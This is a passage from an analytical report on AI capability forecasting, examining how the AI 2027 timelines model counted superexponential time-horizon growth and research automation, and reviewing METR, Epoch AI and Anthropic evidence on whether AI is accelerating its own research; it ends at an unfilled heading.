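The correction also repaired the backcast of uplift, because the intended equation can never give a value below 1. To check the backcast, the group collected six people's estimates of the uplift from past AI models before looking at the equation's values. The values matched the estimates to within their uncertainty. However, all six people had some connection to the group, and none of their numbers was a measurement. The agreement shows that the corrected model, unlike the published code, matches what its authors believe about the past, but this is a fairly weak test.

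The correction changed how well the model's backcasts of the time horizon fit METR's data. In the published code, the backcast with a constant doubling time fit decently, and the one with shrinking doubling times fit poorly. After the correction, the backcast with shrinking doubling times fit much better, while the one with a constant doubling time fit worse for the three earliest AI models and better for those from 2024 onward. The group had not compared the backcasts with the data before publication and attributes much of the good fit to luck.

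In the published code, the pace of progress falls steeply as the simulation runs backward, and titotal estimated that it was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to three and a half implies a rate 100% faster. The periods don't match exactly, but the automation term as coded would explain most of METR's speed-up without a superexponential trend, as Johnson had said. When shrinking doubling times are added, the model curves more sharply than the past data, which is why that backcast looked poor.

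In the intended version, AI help had raised the overall pace by at most 5% when the simulation began. An increase that small explains almost none of METR's speed-up, so the speed-up can still be evidence for something else. Johnson's objection therefore holds for the code that produced the published dates, but is much weaker against the model Lifland meant to build.

A curve that titotal fitted to METR's data shows roughly how much acceleration the data contained. With no automation term, the best fit had each doubling taking about 8.4% less time than the last. The 10% reduction in the AI 2027 model already exceeds that, so the past data left no room for a second strong source of acceleration.

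The fit is weak evidence about the future, though. titotal found another three-parameter curve that matched the data just as well. For 2030, it predicts a horizon of a few months, whereas the fitted superexponential curve predicts an infinite one. The group agreed that many different curves fit the data.

### A smaller overlap in the other model

Lifland's preferred model contains a version of the same mistake. It starts its time horizon calculation later, when AI systems match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The authors had to guess the doubling time at that point, and they lowered it to a median of about three months, partly because the trend might have accelerated by then.

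They then used this shorter doubling time in every run, including those in which the doubling time was supposed to stay constant. As titotal pointed out, this adds some superexponential growth to runs that exclude it by definition. The model thus counts the possibility of superexponential growth in the 45% of runs assigned to it and again, to a lesser degree, in all the others.

The AI Futures Project accepted that this was not ideal but said that the time horizon played only a small part in that model. But by titotal's count, the time horizon accounts for 18 of the roughly 42 months of progress between that point and a Superhuman Coder. Separate doubling times for the three growth patterns would have avoided the problem.

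### What the corrections changed

The group paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for their criticisms. After all the corrections and improvements, Lifland's median in the time horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Hardly any of those 27 months came from correcting double counting. The first 18 came from an update in May 2025 that Johnson had prompted. Its largest change added about 13 months by better modeling diminishing returns, where each further gain in software requires more research effort than the last. New assumptions about when superexponential growth begins added about five months, and several smaller changes roughly cancelled out. The remaining nine months came from fixing the bug that titotal's backcast had exposed. Neither the update nor the bug fix corrected the baseline,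 which the group left for its next model.

The change in when superexponential growth begins reduces the overlap in evidence, although that wasn't its stated purpose. The share of runs in which doubling times shrank from the start fell from 45% in the April version to 25% in the May version. In most of the other May runs, doubling times stayed constant at first and began to shrink at some longer horizon, so about 90% of runs eventually became superexponential. titotal correctly objected that METR's recent speed-up could not justify superexponential growth that had not yet begun. For the same reason, the runs with a later start don't use the speed-up twice, and their superexponential growth depends entirely on the conceptual arguments.

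In the update, Lifland also named the two sources of superexponential growth, an "inherent" one and research automation, and published results with each switched off. Johnson had asked for tests of this kind. They show how much each term contributes to the forecast but not whether the terms overlap, because switching off either of two terms for the same process would still change the forecast.

### The graph with 15% instead of 10%

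Most people who saw a time horizon forecast from AI 2027 saw a graph on its website that the timelines model had not produced. The graph's caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. titotal thought this was misleading, especially after members of the AI 2027 group had compared newly released AI systems with the curve and presented the match as support for AI 2027.

The higher figure, 15%, is a legitimate stand-in for automation because the curve had no separate term for it, and it is about the right size. At Lifland's median values, if each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, the model reaches the ten-year horizon after 28 months. With a 10% reduction and automation included as he intended, it takes 26 months. Adding automation to the 15% reduction would shorten the 28 months to about 20.

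The curve on the website did not match its caption. From the graph, titotal estimated that the horizon took about a year and a half to double from 8 to 16 seconds and only a year to double again, a reduction of a third. Months later, the group found that the code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical runs for a March 2027 arrival, but was at a similar level at the start of 2027.

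The group apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have plotted a run of the model or labelled the graph more clearly. It also argued that the mistake had understated its case, because new AI models would have looked even better against the lower horizons that the timelines model actually predicted for 2025. But *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that those results were mostly evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling, not about whether the doublings were getting shorter.

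## Why might time horizons accelerate without research automation?

The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons. An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential trend can reach. Long tasks also depend on general skills such as planning, so a system that can handle month-long projects may need little more to handle year-long ones. Both reasons concern how the horizon responds to effective compute, and both would apply even if people did all the research. A forecaster can therefore count them separately from research automation. But neither reason indicates much about when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and METR's data can't settle those questions.

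### An infinite horizon from finite compute

METR's researchers made the first argument in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which also reported the original measurements. If a system succeeds more than 80% of the time at every task length, its 80% horizon is infinite. The AI Futures Project applies the argument to effective compute. An exponential trend gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of effective compute, so if developers can build such a system with a finite amount, the horizon must have outgrown every exponential trend by that point.

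This only concerns the end of the curve. The horizon could double at a constant rate until it reached ten working years, then jump to infinity, and a forecast for a Superhuman Coder that needs a ten-year horizon would not change. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the acceleration could come this late but considers such a sudden change unlikely.

How sharply the trend bends is just as uncertain, because any constant d below 1 eventually leads to an infinite horizon. With d = 0.99, the 16 doublings that Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need require 7% less effective compute than on an exponential trend. With d = 0.9, they require 49% less.

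A superhuman system also might not have an infinite horizon. METR measures how often an AI system succeeds, not whether it beats people, so a system could be better than any programmer at thousand-year tasks and still fail most of them. AI 2027 itself raised this problem. titotal noted that infinite horizons were the forecasters' only argument for a curve that reaches infinity, and that they were not willing to endorse that argument.

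Lifland described three possibilities for a system with better long-term planning than people. Its success rate could rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or fall below 80% at some extreme length. Its 80% time horizon is finite only in the last case, which he considered much less likely than the other two.

His reasoning depends on a condition that METR doesn't impose. A success counts only if the AI works as fast as a typical person doing similar tasks at the AI company, using a share of the company's automation compute that matches the share of its human coders the task would occupy. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and compute, which could make them easier for the AI relative to people.

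Lifland tested this idea by imagining the company's own coders sped up 100 times. In the time a normal coder has for one attempt, a sped-up coder can make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% if p is more than about 1.6%. With a million-fold speed-up, p only has to exceed 1.6 in a million. The exercise made Lifland more confident that superintelligent systems would have infinite horizons.

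But attempts at the same task are not independent. A coder who fails at a ten-year project for lack of some crucial idea will probably fail the next 99 times too. Current AI systems show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if an AI's chance of success depended only on task length, its repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Extra attempts therefore help less than the formula suggests, and the coder still has to recognise a success when it comes.

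The AI Futures Project also sketches an argument for the case in which the horizon is finite but enormous, such as a million years. Reaching that from 320 minutes takes about 28 doublings, or 11 powers of ten in effective compute at the earlier rate of 0.40 powers of ten per doubling. If other evidence suggests that superintelligence requires less compute than this, the horizon still has to grow faster than the exponential trend. However, this argument depends on an estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence, which is hardly easier to estimate than d.

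### Skills that carry over from one long task to another

The second argument is about what makes long tasks difficult. Someone working on a project that lasts months breaks it into subtasks and attempts them one at a time, trying again or revising the plan when one fails. Lifland calls the skills this requires "long-horizon agency": planning, judging which directions are promising, decomposing tasks, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more long-horizon agency.

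An AI has to acquire specialised knowledge separately for each subject, but getting better at noticing its own mistakes improves its performance on every long task. Lifland therefore expects doublings at long horizons to need smaller increases in effective compute.

In a simple model, a task is a chain of steps, and failing any step means failing the task. An AI that fails at 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At a failure rate of 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 0.25%, 277. Each doubling of length requires halving the failure rate, so if every halving takes the same effective compute, growth is exponential.

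If the AI learns to catch and repair 90% of its mistakes, it can complete chains of steps about ten times as long, a one-time gain of more than three doublings. Doublings will keep getting easier only if each further halving of the uncorrected mistakes takes less effort than the last. General skills might have this effect, but their importance for long tasks doesn't show that they do.

Lifland estimated the size of the bend from his own experience of coding. He thinks it becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months, because a four-month project seems to involve much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, a bigger difference than between a four-hour task and a one-hour task. He judged how difficult several fourfold jumps were before checking which values of d his judgments implied.

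| Jumps compared | Implied d | Effective compute for the later jump, relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hours, then 1 to 4 weeks | about 0.93 | about 68% |
| 1 to 4 weeks, then 1 to 4 years | about 0.7 | about 13% |

The last column assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. Lifland doesn't consider these estimates strong evidence, but he gives them weight because there is so little other evidence. They suggest that d falls as the horizon gets longer, so a curve with a single d bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was equally simple and fitted his intuitions better.

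For its next model, the group kept a constant d with a median of 0.92. It says it did not choose 0.7 partly because a curve with that value fits past data poorly. The poor fit is a good reason not to use 0.7 at every horizon, but it does not test Lifland's second estimate, which concerns horizons that no AI system had reached.

titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier in this way, especially for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. Examples and tutorials are much more common for short tasks. An amateur might complete a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. The AI 2027 authors had also wondered whether each increase in task length would require a lot of training on tasks of that length. If so, doublings could get harder, since a month-long training task takes longer to attempt than a day-long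 one and gives less frequent feedback.

titotal wanted a measurement of how difficulty changes with length, in place of intuitions. The comparison by Whitfill and colleagues, which found almost no bend, is the closest thing to one so far, but it says little about horizons of weeks.

### Human working time or intrinsic difficulty?

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of task length. It can mean the time that people who complete the task spend working on it, which is how METR measures it and how the AI Futures Project uses it. It can also stand for the task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps or subtasks it contains.

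titotal's objection to infinite horizons shows why this matters. A person with a thousand years could accomplish a great deal, and a person with Graham's number of years, an integer far too large to write out, could accomplish vastly more. Treating an AI's horizon as infinite therefore seemed unreasonable to titotal. If length means the number of steps, this is a strong objection, because there is always a longer task. In the chain model, an infinite horizon requires a failure rate of exactly zero. But if length means human working time, the AI only has to do what people can do, reliably and quickly enough. A task that nobody could ever finish has no length on this scale.

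The first argument therefore fails if length means intrinsic difficulty, because being better than people at everything no longer guarantees an infinite horizon. The second argument still holds in a weaker form, because planning and error correction help with tasks that have many steps. But the horizon need not approach infinity, so the acceleration could be slight or fade out. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could either speed up or slow down on an intrinsic scale.

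The group doesn't expect every measure of capability to accelerate. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks without using how long tasks take people, will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and eventually level off. On that view, an AI's general capability could improve steadily while its time horizon rose sharply, because the horizon compares the AI with people.

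The group prefers human time partly because it has seen no precise definition of intrinsic difficulty that extends to very capable systems. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* goes further in making the measure relative to people, proposing that an AI reaches human level when it is at least as reliable as people at every task length. A superhuman system would then have an infinite horizon even if it fails too often to have one under the method behind METR's published horizons.

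For METR's existing tasks, the difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian estimated is close to intrinsic. If ability on this scale rises steadily with effective compute, each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute where difficulty rises more slowly with human time. So if the second argument is right, difficulty should rise more slowly with human time at long task lengths.

Difficulty clearly levels off in only one range of task lengths, between 2 and 30 minutes. These tasks are far shorter than those where Lifland expects long-horizon skills to dominate, and horizon doublings returned to their normal pace after that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours. It could level off again, which would speed up horizon growth, or rise unusually steeply, which would slow it.

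### Where the curve reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes a time t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

t₁(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total approaches t₁/(1 − d). The same formula works if t₁ is an amount of effective compute. If the first doubling takes 0.40 powers of ten of effective compute and d = 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after effective compute grows by five powers of ten.

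The present horizon and the required horizon affect only n, the number of doublings between them, and n does not appear in the limit. titotal pointed out that the AI 2027 curve would therefore predict a Superhuman Coder before the end of 2029 even if the present horizon were one nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years.

The group's reply, that a lower present horizon should come with a longer doubling time, amounts to shifting the whole curve to the right. If the doubling time is t₁ at the present horizon H₀, then at any other horizon H it is

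t₁ × (H/H₀)^(log₂ d)

With d = 0.9, the doubling time is 42% longer for every tenfold reduction in the horizon. An AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would then be nearly 250 years from an infinite horizon, instead of less than four. Lifland also illustrates the reply with future forecasters, who would see very short doubling times when horizons are 100 years. It would make no sense for them to assume that doublings had been just as short when horizons were 15 minutes.

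This solves the nanosecond problem but not the trillion-year one. Raising the required horizon still adds very little time, because the later doublings are so short. The modelers can accept that, since they expect superhuman systems to manage tasks of any length. But the result depends on d staying the same over dozens of doublings that nobody has observed, and Lifland's estimates suggest that it doesn't. The end point is therefore much less certain than the formula makes it look. If d is 0.93 until the horizon reaches a working month and 0.7 from then on, an infinite horizon is about 2.4 powers of ten away from today's 320 minutes, instead of the five it would be if d stayed at 0.93.

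### What curve fits can distinguish

The same formula makes it possible to compare d with the hyperbolas that people have fitted to METR's data. Each doubling multiplies the time left before the end point by d, so the horizon is proportional to

1 / (time left)^q, where d = 2^(−1/q)

An ordinary hyperbola has q = 1, which means d = 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With q = 2, d is about 0.71. The AI 2027 model uses d = 0.9, which corresponds to q of about 6.6. As q increases further, the curve approaches an exponential. METR's finding that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola is therefore evidence against very strong acceleration, but barely evidence against mild acceleration.

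Which curve fits best can also depend on the fitting method. After METR measured GPT-5, the LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* reported that a hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. Its author later acknowledged a big error in the comparison, which fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting to the horizons minimises errors in hours, so the latest models dominate the fit, while fitting to the logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. When a reader fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential had about half the squared error of a hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when the reader used logarithms for both.

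Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which argues for the opposite conclusion. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that growth had already begun to slow, with the turning point on 6 June 2025. Their curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair.

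New models soon exceeded this curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling should have been below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a lower confidence limit of 5.3 hours.

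Ge and colleagues make a better argument with their second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of several S-curves can keep growing rapidly as long as a new one takes over when the last levels off. A steady exponential may therefore depend on a series of breakthroughs, with no guarantee of another. A speed-up could also depend on them, since a new technology's early phase can make the trend steeper for a while without making later doublings easier.

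To avoid mismatched methods, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four trends with a single statistical model that estimates task difficulty and AI ability together. All four fitted the past about equally well, but their average forecasts for the 50% horizon differed widely.

| Trend in AI ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
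| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (can bend either way) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The fitted power law was superexponential, so within that family of curves the data didn't support a slowdown. But the levelling-off curve fitted just as well, so a slowdown remains possible. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so METR's data contained almost no information about it. The uncertainty is even larger than these fits suggest, because Moss treated the human task times as exact. Adding METR's older models didn't show which of the four trends fits best either, but it revealed a kink in the data that looks more like a single change of pace than a gradual bend.

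A bend as mild as the group's d = 0.92 takes a long time to detect. If the doubling time starts at 4.3 months, Moss's estimate for the straight-line trend, then after a year and a half the horizon is only 1.6 times what it would be without the bend. By comparison, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. After two and a half years, the horizon is about seven times what it would be without the bend, which would be easier to detect. But research automation could have produced the same gap by then, so the chart alone wouldn't show that the doublings had become easier.

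## What caused the faster progress since 2024?

The faster progress since 2024 probably has two main causes. The speed-up that began in 2024 came mostly from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. AI contributed too little to research at that point to explain much of it. Progress at Anthropic then seems to have sped up again from late 2025, and by autumn 2026 AI help with research was probably the larger cause there. A forecaster who treats the whole period as one acceleration can easily count it twice, once as evidence that the time horizon trend has steepened and once as evidence for research automation.

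### Five explanations

Forecasters have proposed several causes, and each predicts something different about other benchmarks and about the years ahead.

| Explanation | Effect on other benchmarks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems speed up research | Faster progress | The effect grows as the systems improve |
| Companies scale up reinforcement learning | Faster progress where a program can check the answers | The effect fades once this training takes up most of the compute |
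| Models use more compute at inference, when they work on a task | Faster progress where the test allows it | The effect lasts as long as spending per task keeps growing |
| Long tasks become relatively easier (the bend) | None | The effect gets stronger |
| METR changed its tasks | None | The effect happens once |

The last explanation is the easiest to measure. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. On a log scale, where successive factors add up, that is about a quarter of the total drop from the long-run 196 days. The other three quarters had already appeared on the old tasks.

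Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. That can't be the main explanation either, because the horizon kept doubling quickly long after frontier models passed that range in early 2025.

### The break in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI also found a speed-up outside METR's tasks, in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. By comparison, growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

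The size of the break depends on a slow stretch just before it. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose only from 125.8 to 127.3 in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the gain before the break came from models released in 2021 and 2022, and Epoch AI urges caution about scores from before 2023. If progress merely paused after GPT-4 and then caught up, a fit with one break would exaggerate the lasting change. Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

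Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and a score on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data, checked how well they predicted later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months, which penalises curves that fit the past well but extrapolate badly.

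On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started higher than the other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoother curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

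WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If AI help had made research faster across the board, one would expect some acceleration here too. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

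OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the index, and scored 135.2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already raised the best score to 132.3 in May, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.1, though neither was a reasoning model. So something other than reasoning models probably caused part of the early speed-up, unless the April date for the break is a few months off.

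Epoch AI doesn't try to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute. Companies expanded both within a few months, and the two depend on each other, because models learn to use long chains of reasoning well through reinforcement learning. The three measures that accelerated also overlap, so they provide much less evidence than three independent measures would. They consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and they cover many of the same models.

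### Kokotajlo's argument against a bend

In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered whether METR's steeper recent trend was a sign of superexponential growth and leaned against it. He gives two reasons in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. First, other benchmarks had sped up as well, even though nobody expects them to bend upward the way time horizons might. Second, AI companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning a lot in 2024, which was a plausible alternative explanation.

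The comparison with other benchmarks is good evidence against a bend. The AI Futures Project expects Epoch AI's index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a faster rise suggests that effective compute grew faster. If the time horizon had also bent upward, it should have sped up by more than the index. Epoch AI found that the time horizon sped up by 40% and the index by 90%. These figures come from different periods and noisy data, so they don't rule out a small bend, but a bend isn't needed to explain them.

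Kokotajlo also expected the effect of reinforcement learning to run out. A company can scale up a small part of its training very quickly, but not once that part uses most of the compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, it reaches half of the total after just under three years. From then on, its share can at most double, and in the long run it can grow no faster than the total.

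He therefore thought progress would fall back towards its long-run rate, probably within a year or two. He considered it possible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the start of the final rise towards an infinite horizon.

The index showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. Its highest score was then 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or about 19 points a year. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's account of 2024, because a new cause could have taken over as reinforcement learning faded. Research automation is the obvious candidate, and it would speed up other benchmarks too. His comparison between benchmarks can't distinguish automation from reinforcement learning, so any argument that automation wasn't the cause in 2024 has to rely on the size of automation's effect.

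### How much of the speed-up could automation explain?

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four means that the horizon grows 1.75 times as fast. The AI 2027 model put uplift at 1.1 when its forecast began. Measured in logarithms, a factor of 1.1 makes up

ln 1.1 / ln 1.75 = 0.095 / 0.560 = 17%

of the speed-up. This assumes that AI help speeds up all progress. If software research accounts for half of progress and the growth of compute for the other half, as in the AI 2027 code, an uplift of 1.1 raises the overall pace by only 5%. Its share is then about 9%.

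Both figures are high estimates of automation's contribution. The AI Futures Project later estimated uplift in 2024 at 1.03 to 1.08, which would explain only 3% to 14% of the speed-up. Faster research also takes months to affect a finished model, so a model released in 2024 mostly reflects the weaker AI tools of 2023. To explain the whole speed-up, uplift would have had to reach 1.75 if it applied to all progress, or 2.5 if it applied only to software.

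That reasoning holds for 2024 but not for a trend measured in 2026, when uplift may be much larger. The table shows what share of a 1.75-fold speed-up different uplift values would explain.

| Average uplift while the trend was measured | Share if AI speeds up all progress | Share if AI speeds up only the software half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 60% | 33% |
| 1.7 | 95% | 54% |

A trend can therefore stay steady while its causes change. Suppose that the horizon still doubles every four months in 2026, but AI now makes all progress 1.7 times as fast. Without AI help, the doubling time would be 6.8 months, almost the old rate. The boost from reinforcement learning would have faded, as Kokotajlo expected, and automation would have made up the difference. A forecaster who saw only the unchanged slope and applied an uplift of 1.7 would count all of the present automation twice and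 get a doubling time of 2.4 months.

### What uplift measurements show

The size of the uplift now matters a great deal, and it is hard to measure. METR's 2025 randomised trial had the cleanest design. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes how METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own work, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

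The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If by that they meant 20% less time, the tasks took about one and a half times as long as they thought.

The trial supports a low estimate of uplift up to early 2025, at least for experts working on code they know well. It doesn't rule out higher uplift in 2026, because the models have improved so much since. It also didn't cover other ways AI might help a research company, such as making it worthwhile to run experiments that nobody would have had time to program. The gap between believed and measured uplift remains more relevant than the estimate itself, since most later evidence comes from asking people.

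Staff at Anthropic report far larger gains. A LessWrong discussion started by the pseudonymous user wunan quotes an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, in which heavy users estimated their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3. Participants in the discussion doubted these figures because of METR's trial. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such surveys.

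By October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimates came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

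Kwa's formula from earlier shows how large that last difference can be. If α is 0.25, multiplying research labour by 12 raises research output by a factor of only 12^0.25, or 1.86, because compute for experiments stays the same. A poll result of 12 is therefore compatible with a doubling of progress, but the two would not confirm each other if a forecaster had picked α to make them match.

Measures of output have a similar problem. Kwa has tried to infer the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from how much more code the company produces, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. If researchers spend half of their time on work other than coding, and every result needs fixed amounts of both, even instantaneous coding could only double code output. A larger increase would mean that they were writing more code per result, perhaps by testing more ideas without more of them turning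 out well, and code output would then grow faster than research.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has also measured how much of its research AI does, in an index published in September 2026. The index divides the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, each rated monthly from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. In August, AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but no part was fully automated.

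Claude made the ratings. They matched staff ratings exactly in 59% of cases and came within one level in 97%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the use of Claude is probably not the index's biggest weakness. The bigger problem is that a share of tasks can't be converted directly into a speed. If the 26% had been fully automated and AI had not helped with anything else, Kwa's formula would give a labour factor of 1.35 and, with α at 0.25, a research uplift of just 1.08. Any larger uplift has to come from AI's help with the other tasks, and the index does not measure how much that help speeds up the work.

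Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much weaker at choosing goals. A company that runs ten times as many experiments will not learn ten times as much if people still have to decide which ones are worth running and the chips to run them are scarce.

In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement is therefore closer to the higher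 estimates that followed than it appears, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these numbers.

### A second speed-up since October 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

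This doubling is in addition to the 2024 speed-up, because METR's comparison period begins just before Epoch AI's break. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as the faster rate in Epoch AI's data. Since October 2025, they have gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

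METR's estimate depends on which models it includes, and much of the recent evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses.

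METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it added models from other developers. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up, 1.4 is closer to the truth, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. The public frontier gives some support to the lower figure, as it has risen 19 points a year since GPT-5, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 15.

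METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. If the total speedup is a doubling, 80% of it on a log scale is a factor of 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. METR's wider range for the total speedup, 1.3 to 3, would put AI's factor between 1.2 and 2.4 if its share stayed the same. If AI speeds up only software research, and software research is half of progress, then speeding up all progress by 1.74 requires speeding up software research by about 2.5. The factors 1.74 and 2.5 describe the same situation, so a forecaster has to check which one to use in a given model.

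METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, though the same compute may have shifted towards more effective kinds of training. METR also says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The automation index fits this, because Claude still led only 1% of the work in March 2026, several months after the pace had picked up. Ordinary AI assistance could have had an effect earlier, and METR was told that it still contributes more than autonomous work.

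The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Members of METR's team also disagreed about the estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

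METR gives two reasons its figure could be too high. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index also favours tasks that a program can check, and AI may have improved less at real research. Naam's much shorter horizons for companies' real research tasks would be evidence against the speed-up only if the gap between real and checkable tasks has been growing, because a constant gap would not affect the measured rate of progress.

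### A one-time jump or a feedback loop?

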